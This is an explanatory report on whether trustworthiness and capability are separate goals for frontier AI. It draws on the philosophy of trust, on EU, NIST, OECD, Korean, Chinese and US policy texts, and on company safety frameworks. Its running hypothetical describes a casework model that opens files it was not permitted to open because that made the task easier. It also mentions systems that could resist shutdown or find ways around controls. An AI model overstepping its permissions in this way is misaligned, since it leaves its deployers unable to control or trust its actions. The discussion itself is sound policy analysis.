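# Whether trustworthiness can be separated from capability as a goal for frontier AI

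## The question and the concepts it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems people build on them. Governments and the companies that develop these models say they want the models to be trustworthy as well as capable, but often don't say whether those are two goals or one.

The question becomes practical when someone has to choose between models. Suppose a ministry can fund one of two models to help its staff with casework, and tries both on the same 100 tasks. It tells both models to open only the files that the caseworker has opened, and to ask before sending anything outside the department. Model A completes 80 of the tasks and model B completes 70, but A oversteps the instructions in 10 of the 100 tasks and B in 2. The ministry has a strategy that promises "trustworthy AI", and the officials who wrote it meant the phrase to cover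 both getting tasks right and keeping to instructions. The strategy therefore doesn't help the ministry choose, because officials could cite it in support of either model.

The 80 and the 70 measure performance, which is how well a system does on a task or test, usually expressed as a success rate. Capability is what a system can do when someone fully draws out its abilities. Performance can fall short of capability. Model B, for example, might complete more tasks with clearer prompts, more time or better tools.

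### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of a person or institution towards someone or something it depends on. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that trust can rest on good evidence and still go to someone who does not deserve it, and reserves the term "well-grounded" for trust in a person who is in fact trustworthy. An advertising campaign can raise public confidence in an AI model without changing the model, and people can distrust a well-behaved model because another company's product failed. Opinion surveys and rates of use therefore measure trust rather than trustworthiness.

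In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. They note that scholars sometimes use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of a system and sometimes to mean how the people who depend on the system perceive it. The choice of meaning matters for a public goal because a government that aims at the perception can reach its target by persuasion alone.

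Trust also differs from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier shows that people can rely on others without trusting them, using the case of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. But on her account, they have lost confidence in other people's good will. People who trust can also be let down or betrayed, which is not true of people who merely rely. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

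Predictable behaviour is therefore not enough to make a model trustworthy. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news. He is predictable, and his predictability stops people from taking the risk of telling him anything. A model that overstepped its instructions in the same way every time would be predictable too. The ministry could plan around it, but would have no reason to let it work on the files unsupervised.

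Baier's appeal to good will is harder to apply to AI, and it is one source of the argument that AI cannot be trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of the objections to applying it even to people. People trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. These objections do not affect Baier's account of trusting as entrusting, in which one party trusts another with a particular thing and the trusted party has some discretion over how to look after it. In her example of a failure, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He means well and may paint it well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way because nobody put the walls in his care. Model A's ten oversteps are failures of the same kind, and finishing the task well does not excuse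 them.

### Two analyses of trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into three characteristics. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that person finds acceptable.

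They used the example of an employee looking for a mentor to show that each of the three characteristics can be present while another is missing. A knowledgeable and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use the employee's confession of mistakes in whatever way helped the company most. A devoted mentor who did not know how the organisation worked could seriously damage the employee's career. The three characteristics may still be related.

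That argument concerns how one person in an organisation perceives another, so it describes the grounds on which people judge trustworthiness and only indirectly the property itself. The claim that the three can vary independently also rests on imagined cases like the mentor. These cases show that ability and integrity differ in meaning, but finding out how often people or AI models have one without the other requires data.

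The philosopher Katherine Hawley, in *How to be trustworthy* (2019), instead defined trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who regularly eats the leftovers relies on the colleague but has no complaint on a day when there are none. If the two have arranged to eat together, the colleague has made a commitment, and the person who goes hungry has reason to expect an apology. Because this account does not depend on the colleague's motives, it is easier to apply to an AI system than one based on good will.

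Avoiding unfulfilled commitments takes diligence in carrying out existing ones and caution about taking on more. In a short essay for *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) listed some people who fail: a scheming manipulator, a very nice person who cannot refuse a request and so takes on too much and misses deadlines, and someone who overestimates his own skill. Only the manipulator is dishonest, and Hawley thought the other kinds of failure were much more common. She also described an opposite vice, hedging every offer and volunteering nothing for fear of getting it wrong.

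Mayer and colleagues treat competence as a component of trustworthiness, so other things being equal, more ability in the relevant domain makes someone more trustworthy. For Hawley, competence limits the commitments a trustworthy person can take on. Suppose a modest model accepts 40 kinds of casework, handles them properly and passes everything else to a human. It has no unfulfilled commitments, while a far stronger model that accepts 100 kinds and mishandles 20 has many. On Hawley's account, a gain in capability can therefore leave trustworthiness unchanged, or lower it, if the developer uses the gain to have the system take on more than it can manage.

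The same reasoning seems to favour a model that accepts no tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about a friend who never commits to anything, and gives Hawley's answer that friendship and work commit people to taking on further commitments. Likewise, if a ministry buys a model for casework, a model that declines every case fails to do what its supplier committed to.

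Both analyses therefore make competence, the ability to do what others rely on one to do, part of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness and capability then partly overlap by definition, so evidence that more capable models are more trustworthy in some respect does not settle whether the two goals are the same. The useful question is what remains of trustworthiness once competence is removed. In the 1995 model, benevolence and integrity remain. In Hawley's account, what remains is care over what one takes on and follow-through on what one could do. This report calls the remainder commitment, meaning holding to one's obligations and limits. Applied to AI, the term does not imply sincerity or inner resolve. A model's obligations and limits come from the people who build, deploy and instruct it, and its commitment is how reliably it keeps to them within its ability.

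Competence is not fully separable from the rest of trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that competence may include moral skills, such as knowing what honesty or care requires. Knowing the limits of one's ability is also an ability. Some conduct that looks like commitment may therefore improve only because a system has become better at understanding what people ask of it.

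### Capability and propensity

Applying the subtraction to an AI model also requires the concept of propensity. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do several things, as opposed to what it is able to do. For example, a model that can send a file outside the department but hardly ever does so without asking has a high capability and a low propensity to send it unasked.

Suppose the ministry's evaluators review model A's ten oversteps. In six of them, the model had lost track of which files the caseworker had opened, and it gave the wrong list when the evaluators asked. These are failures of competence, and a more capable model would probably make fewer of them. In the other four, the model could state the rule and list the open files correctly, but it opened another file anyway because that made the task easier. These are failures of commitment. There is no particular reason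 to expect a more capable model to make fewer of them, and it might be able to reach more files. If both of model B's oversteps were lapses of tracking, then model A had four failures of commitment and model B had none. In a trial of 100 tasks, that difference could still be due to chance, so the ministry would want a longer trial before paying for the difference.

A clean record also needs scrutiny, because it is evidence of commitment only if the system was able to do the wrong thing. A weak model that could not work out how to open other files would never overstep, and we could learn nothing about its propensities from its perfect score.

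### The model, the organisation and the state

In Baier's scheme, someone trusts a particular party with a particular thing. The phrase "trustworthy AI" specifies neither the party nor the thing. In public documents, the party can be any of at least three: the model, the organisation that develops or runs it, and the state that governs them. Competence and commitment take different forms in each.

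| What may deserve trust | Competence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It completes the casework correctly | It keeps to the files that the caseworker has opened |
| The organisation behind it | Its staff can find dangerous behaviour before release | It delays a release when its own published rules require a delay |
| The state that governs it | Its inspectors understand what they inspect | It applies its rules to companies that it also wants to see succeed |

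Evidence that one of the three is trustworthy does not show that the others are. A model can behave well for a year until its developer replaces it overnight with a version that nobody at the ministry has tried. A conscientious company can release a model with faults that its staff lacked the means to find. A state can write sound rules and then fail to staff the inspectorate. In each case, someone could truthfully say that one part of the arrangement deserved trust.

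Philosophers disagree over whether an organisation can be trustworthy in the full sense or merely reliable, though Hawley observed in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that anyone would rather work for a trustworthy company and go to a trustworthy hospital. In a 1996 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones held that we can trust only things with wills, but she read "will" generously enough to include firms and government bodies. Machinery, in her view, is something we rely on. She allowed for trust in artificial agents, but the non-human agents she named were institutions, so it is unclear from the passage whether an AI model can be trusted or only relied on. A ministry that doubts a model can deserve trust can still ask whether the model's developer does, and whether the model keeps within its limits.

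### Four senses of "distinct"

Whether trustworthiness and capability are distinct goals depends on what "distinct" means, and there are four things it can mean here.

- Two goals are distinct in definition if they differ in meaning. One can describe, without contradiction, a brilliant model that ignores its instructions.
- They are distinct in requirement if what people demand under one can fail while the other succeeds. "Complete 90 tasks in 100" and "open no file that the caseworker has not opened" are requirements of this kind.
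- They are distinct in measurement if scores for them vary separately across systems. If 30 models come out in nearly the same order for trustworthiness as for general ability, the trustworthiness score has told the ministry very little that it did not know.
- They are distinct in pursuit if effort and money can buy one without the other. A grant that raises the share of completed tasks and leaves the rate of overstepping where it was has bought capability alone.

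Trustworthiness and capability may be separable in one sense but not in another. Height and weight, for example, differ in meaning, and a doctor can set a target for one without mentioning the other. Across a population they still rise together, so people's heights give a fair guess at their weights. Better food raises both in a growing child but can change only weight in an adult. Two officials can therefore disagree about whether trustworthiness is separate from capability and both be right, if one means that the words have different meanings and the other means that scores for the two rise together.

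## Reading government definitions of trustworthy AI

Governments and standards bodies have defined trustworthy AI, so officials can check whether the term covers anything beyond performance. Most of the definitions are lists of attributes, and a single heading such as "technical robustness and safety" can combine quite different requirements. Improving a model's accuracy may help it meet some of these requirements without affecting the others.

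### A procedure for reading a definition

A reader can separate the demands in four steps.

1. Find the operative text, the part that sets out what someone should or must do. Titles, forewords and preambles usually give only aims. Note the version, whom the text addresses and whether it binds them.
2. List the attributes, and under each one write down what the text demands. Work from the explanation under the heading, because the heading alone can mislead.
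3. Label each demand as task performance, a limit on the system's conduct, or a duty of the organisation.
4. Count the labels, then ask which demands would remain unmet if the system completed every task correctly.

A demand concerns task performance if a system gets closer to meeting it just by doing its tasks better, as with "Complete 90 tasks in 100". A demand is a limit on conduct if a system can complete the task and still violate the demand, as model A did when it finished the ministry's casework by opening files it had no permission to open. A demand is a duty of the organisation if people can fail to meet it without any change to the system, for example by keeping no record of what the system did. In the previous section's terms, task performance belongs to the model's competence and limits on conduct belong to its commitment. The duties fall on the company or public body behind the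 model.

### The EU guidelines of 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. The guidelines, which are not law, state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019).

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) quotes the group's reason for adding "robust", which is that AI systems can cause unintentional harm "even with good intentions". A devoted mentor can likewise damage a career through ignorance. The group also called each of the three components "necessary but not sufficient", in a sentence that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. It therefore ruled out from the start that technical robustness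 alone could make a system trustworthy.

The three components are too broad to label, since "lawful" alone covers every law that applies to the system. The operative text is the second chapter, which sets out seven requirements. The third chapter turns these into an assessment list. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the list as addressed mainly to developers and deployers. The group published the final list in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist, so the people answering the questions have an interest in the answers.

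Only one of the seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, directly calls for good task performance. Under it, systems should be accurate, reliable and reproducible. They should also be resilient and secure, which largely means that they should keep working under bad or hostile conditions. The requirement also includes a fall-back plan in case something goes wrong, which people have to write even for a model that is right 99 times in 100.

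Four of the requirements contain limits on conduct. Under human agency and oversight, a system should let people make informed decisions, so a system that steered its users without their noticing would break the requirement even if its advice was good. Under the other three, a system should respect privacy, let people know they are dealing with an AI, and avoid unfair bias.

Bias is the hardest of these to label. Suppose a system that screens benefit claims decides correctly for 90% of native speakers and 70% of everyone else, and the developer raises those figures to 95% and 75%. Performance has improved for both groups, but the gap is still 20 points. Raising both figures to 100% would close the gap, though this helps only if the decisions used as the standard were fair. A system that perfectly reproduced a prejudiced office's past decisions would score 100% and still discriminate. Fairness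 therefore belongs with the limits on conduct, although better performance can sometimes help a system meet it.

All seven requirements include duties for the organisation. In the Commission's summary, two of them (accountability, and societal and environmental well-being) consist almost entirely of such duties: arranging audits, offering redress to people the system has harmed, and considering the system's effects on society and the environment.

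### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies use it voluntarily. Its chapter on trustworthiness, excerpted as NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is that the system is valid and reliable. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

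NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base under the other characteristics. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. A system that fails at its task is therefore not trustworthy on NIST's account, but succeeding at the task is not enough either. NIST's examples of undesirable systems include one that is inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent, and one that is accurate but opaque.

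Even the base includes more than performance. Under NIST's account of robustness, which contributes to validity, a system should perform the same way in expected uses and also minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. If the ministry's model met a kind of case nobody had planned for, it could meet the second requirement by passing the case to a human, but it would then complete one fewer task.

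Safety is mainly a limit on conduct: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. It also involves work by the organisation, such as testing, monitoring and keeping the ability to shut the system down. Explainability is harder to classify, because a language model can produce its own explanations and might get better at it. However, NIST's remedies are for people to describe how the system works and why it made a particular recommendation, so the duty falls on the organisation. A fluent but wrong explanation from the model would not fulfil it.

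The table applies the labels to both texts. A dash means that the text makes no direct demand of that kind under the heading.

| Attribute | Task performance | Limit on the system's conduct | Duty of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: human agency and oversight | – | Leaves people able to make informed decisions | Sets up human oversight |
| EU: technical robustness and safety | Is accurate, reliable and resilient | – | Prepares a fall-back plan |
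| EU: privacy and data governance | – | Respects privacy | Controls data quality and access |
| EU: transparency | – | Does not pass for a human | Keeps decisions traceable and explains them |
| EU: diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | – | Avoids unfair bias | Involves the people affected |
| EU: societal and environmental well-being | – | – | Considers effects on society and nature |
| EU: accountability | – | – | Provides for audit and redress |
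| NIST: valid and reliable | Performs as required | Minimises harm in unexpected settings | Tests on realistic data and documents the method |
| NIST: safe | – | Does not endanger people or property | Monitors the system and can shut it down |
| NIST: secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected change | – | Blocks unauthorised access |
| NIST: accountable and transparent | – | – | Gives people information about the system |
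| NIST: explainable and interpretable | – | – | Describes how the system reached its output |
| NIST: privacy-enhanced | – | Does not intrude or expose private facts | Collects and keeps less personal data |
| NIST: fair, with harmful bias managed | – | Does not discriminate | Looks for bias in data and procedures |

The EU requirements contain one entry for task performance, four for limits on conduct and seven for the organisation's duties. The NIST characteristics contain two, four and seven entries in the same categories. Only three of the 25 entries concern task performance.

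These counts depend on judgement, and another reader could defend different labels. Counting fairness and explainability as performance would raise the NIST performance count from two to four. But nobody could reasonably count an audit or a shutdown procedure as performance. The counts also don't measure importance, because drafters can split one requirement into three or combine three into one. For example, NIST lists performance as only one of seven characteristics but makes the other six depend on it.

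NIST adds that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting" and that organisations usually have to make trade-offs. They may have to choose between accurate prediction and interpretability, or accept less accuracy when they use privacy techniques on sparse data. These trade-offs are good evidence that the demands are distinct, since a trade-off requires at least two different goals, but NIST gives no figures on how often the demands conflict. It leaves the choice to the organisation, which should make it openly and give reasons.

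Neither list has a heading for keeping to instructions, and this gap matters for the ministry. Their limits on conduct mostly protect the people a system affects, so model A's opening of files without permission would count as a privacy failure if the files held personal data. If the files held only draft budgets, the ministry would have to argue that the model had failed on oversight or security. Officials who care about a model exceeding its permissions should write that limit into the contract and not assume that "trustworthy" covers it.

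More broadly, any of these headings is hard to turn into requirements a supplier can build to, as Villamizar and colleagues found with the EU requirements. In their example of a hiring platform, "explainability" becomes a requirement that each of the model's decisions come with a plain-language explanation. A tester could check that an explanation is present more easily than that it is true.

### Revisions to the NIST framework

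NIST states on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising version 1.0. It had not published a new version by the end of November 2026, so the seven characteristics still stand, though they may change. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and other trade bodies wrote to the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications" to fit the administration's agenda. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they asked the department to keep the core structure, in which their members had invested heavily.

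NIST has meanwhile supplemented the framework with a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, released in April 2026, and a draft guide to evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August. The announcement of the draft recommends thorough assessment as a way "to build trust and encourage adoption", which are aims for trust rather than for trustworthiness.

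On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations or contracts. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) has the new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. A search for US texts therefore needs both terms, and the new one doesn't mean a higher level of capability.

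### The OECD principles and the ISO/IEC definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding. Its five principles for the people and organisations that build or run AI are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

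The principle on robustness is the part closest to task performance. Under it, systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. In 2024 the member countries moved the text further from performance by adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This duty falls on the organisation, but it presupposes a limit on the system's conduct, because the organisation could not meet this duty if the system resisted being switched off.

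The shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The notes to the definition list reliability, safety, privacy and transparency as examples of characteristics that may apply, depending on the context.

Readers can't classify this definition as being about capability or conduct until the stakeholders have stated their expectations. If a ministry expects only correct casework, trustworthiness means task performance plus a way of checking it. If the ministry also expects the model to keep to the caseworker's files, trustworthiness includes a limit on conduct. This flexibility is useful to engineers, who apply the term to everything from databases to pacemakers. It helps little in working out what a government has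 promised, because a promise of "trustworthy AI" in this sense is a promise to meet expectations that somebody still has to list.

NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from an ISO/IEC vocabulary, but chose its own list of characteristics for trustworthy AI. Because of that list, a system can't satisfy NIST's framework through performance alone, though it might satisfy the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness that way.

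### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 turned some of this language into binding law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) explains that the Act's opening recital includes the aim of promoting trustworthy AI, and that the Act takes the 2019 guidelines into account. Recitals are part of the preamble, though, and the binding text is in the articles.

Article 15 deals most directly with performance. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must also state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The neighbouring articles mostly require the organisation to manage risk, govern data, keep logs, inform deployers and arrange human oversight.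 Article 5 bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation, however accurate the system is.

The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

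Article 15 also covers frontier models only indirectly, when a provider builds one into a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which began to apply in August 2025. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Almost all of this is work for the company, and a more capable model may require more of it.

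Ferrario proposes a way to make the Act's idea of trustworthiness auditable. He builds on Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, and describes a system's trustworthiness as a documented set of commitments to accuracy and robustness as well as fairness and transparency. One of his cases has the same structure as the ministry's choice. A vendor offers border authorities two biometric identification systems that have passed identical tests of accuracy, robustness and safety. One is faster and costs much more. The authorities say the speed makes no difference to passengers who are queueing anyway, while the vendor points to a higher score on its own index of "system operational adequacy". On Ferrario's account, the authorities have to check the documented commitments. If speed is one of them, the faster system can be more trustworthy.

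This makes the dispute easier to settle, but it also lets a supplier present almost any gain in performance as a gain in trustworthiness by adding it to the list. Ferrario creates a further risk by combining the commitments into a single trustworthiness level that officials can monitor over time. Suppose accuracy rises from 80 to 95 while protection of privacy falls from 85 to 75. The average rises from 82.5 to 85 despite the loss of privacy. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and by that rule the system's score falls from 80 to 75. Ferrario does not require a simple average, but officials who use a single score need to know whether gains in accuracy can cancel out losses elsewhere.

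### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and the creation of a foundation for trust, and the law both supports the industry and places obligations on companies. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. Operators of high-impact systems must plan how to manage risk and protect users, have people supervise the systems, and keep records of what they have done. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the life of the system.

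Nearly all of these are duties of the organisation. A company could give every notice and keep every record while selling a mediocre model, and a more accurate model would not make up for failing to tell users that they were dealing with AI. Buyers also learn little directly from the Act about how the model behaves. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before fines, so its enforcement in 2026 gives little evidence of how strictly it will apply the law.

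China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is non-binding guidance from a national cybersecurity standards committee under the country's internet regulator. The committee published it in September 2025, a year after the first version. The framework covers misuse and wider effects on society, as well as weaknesses in the models themselves, such as poor robustness and unreliable output. Better performance could reduce some of those weaknesses.

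The second version added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The principle aims to keep people in control of AI by limiting what the system does and requiring built-in ways to stop it. Of the principles in the government texts compared here, this one comes closest to the commitment the ministry wants from its model. Making a system more capable would not satisfy the principle, and could make it harder to satisfy if the system gained more ways around the controls.

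### The US order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on them in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* quotes both principles from the memorandum. Under the first, models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. Under the second, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers towards ideological dogmas.

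The truth-seeking principle covers both task performance and a limit on conduct. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, it calls on models to prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A model with more knowledge will usually answer more factual questions correctly, which is task performance. But a model can also have the correct answer available and give a different one because the user seems to want it, which breaks a limit on conduct. The principle of ideological neutrality is only a limit on conduct, because a model with excellent knowledge of tax policy could still slant every summary towards one party.

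The order therefore still treats trustworthiness as more than performance, but it changes which limits count. NIST's characteristics include fairness with harmful bias managed, and NIST looks for bias in datasets, organisations and human judgement. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration has recast reducing discriminatory outcomes as ideological interference. Her article is an opinion piece, and the order's defenders would reply that a model is inaccurate if it alters historical facts to make a picture more diverse, whatever its developer intended. The two views conflict most sharply over changes that are not plainly about facts. Suppose a developer adjusts how a model summarises job applications because it had described women's experience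 in weaker terms. Under NIST's framework, this counts as managing harmful bias. Under the order, a contracting officer could ask whether the developer had corrected an error or added an ideological judgement.

Governments elsewhere also include political values in their limits on AI systems' conduct. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese rule, the US principle and the European rule against unfair bias are all limits on the system's conduct, even though a model that satisfied one of them might fail another. Classifying a rule this way helps readers see that a government wants something other than performance, but not whether the government is right to want it.

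The order's two principles do not include privacy, safety or human oversight. Other federal policies deal with these, but incompletely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that OMB's government-wide AI guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that GAO's expert panel had identified (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

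The principles have more force than NIST's voluntary list because they become contract terms. OMB told agencies to include them in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before any extension. Agencies should treat compliance as material to eligibility and payment, and can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there.

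Two large buyers turned the principles into contract language in October 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause that agencies can use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon's procurement policy chief then sent acquisition leaders guidance on AI procurement (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

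The Pentagon's templates mainly impose duties on the supplier. MeriTalk describes provisions that may require suppliers to hand over acceptable-use policies and model documentation, provide a way to report suspect outputs, and respond within 15 business days to a written notice of an apparent violation. An official can easily check whether a reply arrived on time, but judging whether a model is neutral is much harder. A supplier could have complete paperwork for a model that slants its answers.

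### Which texts better performance could satisfy

The table sets out how far a developer could get with each text by improving performance and doing nothing else.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What better performance could satisfy | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Not binding; published in 2019 | Accuracy and reliability | Privacy, oversight, redress |
| NIST framework | Voluntary; NIST is revising it | Most of "valid and reliable", part of security | Safety limits, accountability |
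| OECD principles | Not binding; revised in 2024 | Appropriate functioning | Accountability, the means to override a system |
| ISO/IEC definition | Voluntary standard | Every expectation, if stakeholders care only about results | The means of verifying it |
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Most of Article 15 | Bans, oversight, record-keeping |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Almost nothing | Notices, labels, supervision |
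| China's framework 2.0 | Not binding; published in 2025 | Robustness and reliable output | Human control |
| US order and OMB memorandum | Binding on agencies that buy language models | Part of truth-seeking | Neutrality, disclosure |

Performance could come close to fully satisfying only the ISO/IEC definition, and whether it does depends on what the stakeholders ask for. Two of the other texts also look very much like demands for a more accurate model if a reader quotes Article 15 without the rest of the AI Act, or truth-seeking without neutrality. A strategy that cites one of these texts should therefore state which parts it adopts.

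The definition the ministry adopts can also determine which model it buys. If it adopts the ISO/IEC definition and lists correct casework as its only expectation, model A is more trustworthy because it completed 80 tasks and model B completed 70. If the ministry also expects the model to open only the files the caseworker has opened, A's ten violations and B's two count against them. The officials would then have to decide how much casework to give up for fewer violations, which none of the eight texts specifies.

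## Reading company statements and safety frameworks

The suppliers bidding for the ministry's contract will have published documents about trust and safety. Statements of principle describe what a company values or what it means by trustworthy AI. A safety framework sets out which safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches a given capability. A release decision concerns one finished model. If that model has improved in capability but fallen short on trustworthiness, or the reverse, the decision can show which goal the company puts first.

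### Statements of principle

Companies use "trustworthy" to mean that a system is secure, that it is accurate, that the customer controls it, or that it holds back from something it could do. Of these, better performance directly provides only accuracy. Officials can replace the word with each meaning in turn and see which one the rest of the text supports.

In September 2024, Microsoft defined trustworthy AI as "AI that is secure, safe and private" and called security its top priority. This definition is mainly about protection and doesn't mention accuracy, so a well-protected system that mishandled a third of the ministry's harmless paperwork could arguably satisfy it. Microsoft also wrote that its "commitments and capabilities go hand in hand". By capabilities it meant the security, safety and privacy features it was launching that day, so the statement doesn't mean that trustworthiness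 rises with a model's capability.

IBM uses "trustworthy AI" differently from page to page. *Foundations of trustworthy AI* defines it by transparency, explainability, fairness, robustness and privacy, and adds that companies must be able to direct and monitor their AI, so the emphasis is mostly on customer control. *What is trustworthy AI?* gives more weight to accuracy. It warns that underperforming models can undermine trust and promises "reliable, accurate results", so someone who quoted only this page could fairly report that IBM's trustworthy AI is AI that works. *Responsible AI* returns to control, stating that clients own their data and the insights they draw from it.

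Restraint is the rarest of the four meanings in these texts. IBM comes close with the principle that good design does not sacrifice transparency for a seamless experience, but this principle limits the designers, not the model.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, deals with restraint more directly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent means understanding what people want rather than just following their instructions to the letter. At the ministry, a model might therefore decline to send a file to a caseworker's former colleague even though no rule forbids it, but it might also open a closed file because it infers that the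 caseworker would want the case finished. The ministry would still need its explicit rule about files. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, so the document is evidence of the company's aims, not of how models on sale behave.

### How a safety framework works

Unlike most statements of principle, safety frameworks are based on how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared several developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists features they share, including evaluations designed to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, a timetable for running them, and conditions for halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

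OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows each step of the framework's process.

1. The company sets capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
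2. Evaluators find out whether the model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. After more tests it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold.
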